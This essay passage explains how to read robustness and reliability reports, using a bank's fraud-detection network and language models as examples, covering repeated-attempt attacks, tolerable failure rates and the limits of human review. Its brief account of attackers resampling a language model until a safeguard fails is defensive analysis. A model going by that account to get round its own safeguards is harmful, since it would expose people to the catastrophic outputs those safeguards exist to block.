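A fraudster whose payment the network has blocked can change the amount by a few cents and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of changing the label, the fraudster would have a 50% chance of success after 693 attempts and a 95% chance after 2,995. Blocking a card after ten attempts would reduce the chance to about 1% per card, but someone with 100 stolen cards could make 1,000 attempts and would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

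The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. The network always gives the same label to identical details, and some payments are much closer to the boundary between the labels than others. A violation rate of 0.1% could mean that one payment in 1,000 changes its label after almost any adjustment, while the rest never do. With a language model, an attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly and wait for a different response.

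Report A describes random changes, so it provides little information about an attacker who learns from each failed attempt. Report B rules out success in the cases proved safe, which leaves the attacker only the unresolved 0.8%, but one violation there may be enough. Before relying on either report against fraud, the bank should have someone attack the network with as many attempts as a real fraudster could make.

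### From a rate to a number of failures

At a violation rate of 0.1%, ten million payments a day would produce 10,000 failures a day. The bank may have chosen 0.1% because it sounds small, when its staff could handle only 100 complaints. It would be better to start from the number of failures it can tolerate and calculate the rate:

| Tolerable failures | Highest violation rate | Clean samples needed (95% confidence) |
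|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 a day | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| 1 a day | 0.00001% | about 30 million |
| 1 a year | 0.00000003% | about 11 billion |

At this scale, 3,000 clean samples provide little assurance. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, without any other information, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 payments will include a failure, and the bank processes that many in about 26 seconds.

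The damage per failure matters as much as the number of failures. If the network wrongly blocks a legitimate payment, the customer may only have to call the bank. If it approves a fraudulent one, somebody may lose thousands of dollars. If 9,990 of the 10,000 daily failures cost $1 each and the other ten cost $5,000 each, those ten would account for more than 80% of the total loss. The bank can't learn from a sample with no failures what share of failures will be expensive, so it needs separate tests and separate limits for each kind of failure.

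### What a usable report states

The bank could make its decision only because it knew how the testers had produced each figure. These are the details it would need, with the two reports as examples:

| Detail | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 3,000 cases, each with one payment and one small change | Every case in the stated region |
| Distribution | Random payments from October, with uniform random changes | The same, written as a formula |
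| Estimate or bound | Sampling estimate: violation rate below 0.1% | Proven bound: violation rate at most 0.8% |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided, sample size fixed in advance | None needed, if no step relied on sampling |
| Unresolved share | None | 0.8% |
| Oracle | Comparison of the two labels | Comparison of the two labels |
| Attacker's budget | No attack attempted | No attack attempted on the unresolved cases |
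| Severity | Approved frauds and blocked legitimate payments counted separately | Not distinguished |

For a language model, the report should give the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each and the number of scenarios with at least one failure. It should also give the oracle's error rates, unless the oracle only compares labels. The testers should name the exact software and hardware they used, because a proof about an ideal network may not hold on the deployed system. If a developer forecasts rare failures from a small set of prompts, the report should state how far the forecast extrapolates.

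A report that leaves out one of these details may still be accurate, but the reader has to assume the least favorable value for it. For example, if Report B gave only "99.2% robust" without its unresolved share, the bank would have to treat the other 0.8% as violations and reject the network.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

There is a case for setting a tolerable failure rate even when a single failure could kill many people, though some people argue that no percentage is acceptable then. No aircraft is perfectly safe, so regulators who refused to name a tolerable rate would still be tolerating one every time they approved a flight. The alternative to an imperfect system may also be more dangerous. In the United States, 32,719 people died in road crashes in 2013, so rejecting a self-driving car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would lead to more deaths.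 Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that even a moderately reliable surgical robot could often reduce the risk, because human surgeons make many mistakes.

The strongest objection is that nobody can confirm failure rates as low as those required when failure would be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax their targets to testable levels or give up on confirming them by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

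The objection is more serious for AI services because they are used so often. A critical aircraft system that fails once per billion hours stays safe for decades, but a service with ten million daily uses would fail every 100 days at a rate of one failure per billion uses. The comparison with aviation also holds only if people can recover from each failure and learn from it. Investigators study a crash and manufacturers fix the cause, but people may not get that chance after a failure that kills millions.

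Accepting some percentage of failures makes sense for self-driving cars, because each crash does limited damage and the measured crash rate of human drivers provides a baseline. It is much harder to defend for a language model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because there is no comparable baseline, people are deliberately trying to cause the failures, and tests can't confirm a low enough failure rate. The developer of such a model should change the system so that one bad output cannot lead to catastrophe, for example by restricting who can use the dangerous capability or requiring approval before the model acts.

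Those safeguards can fail too, and human approval is especially easy to overestimate. EASA warns regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If one person can carefully check 2,000 outputs a day, a service with ten million daily uses would need 5,000 reviewers to check them all.
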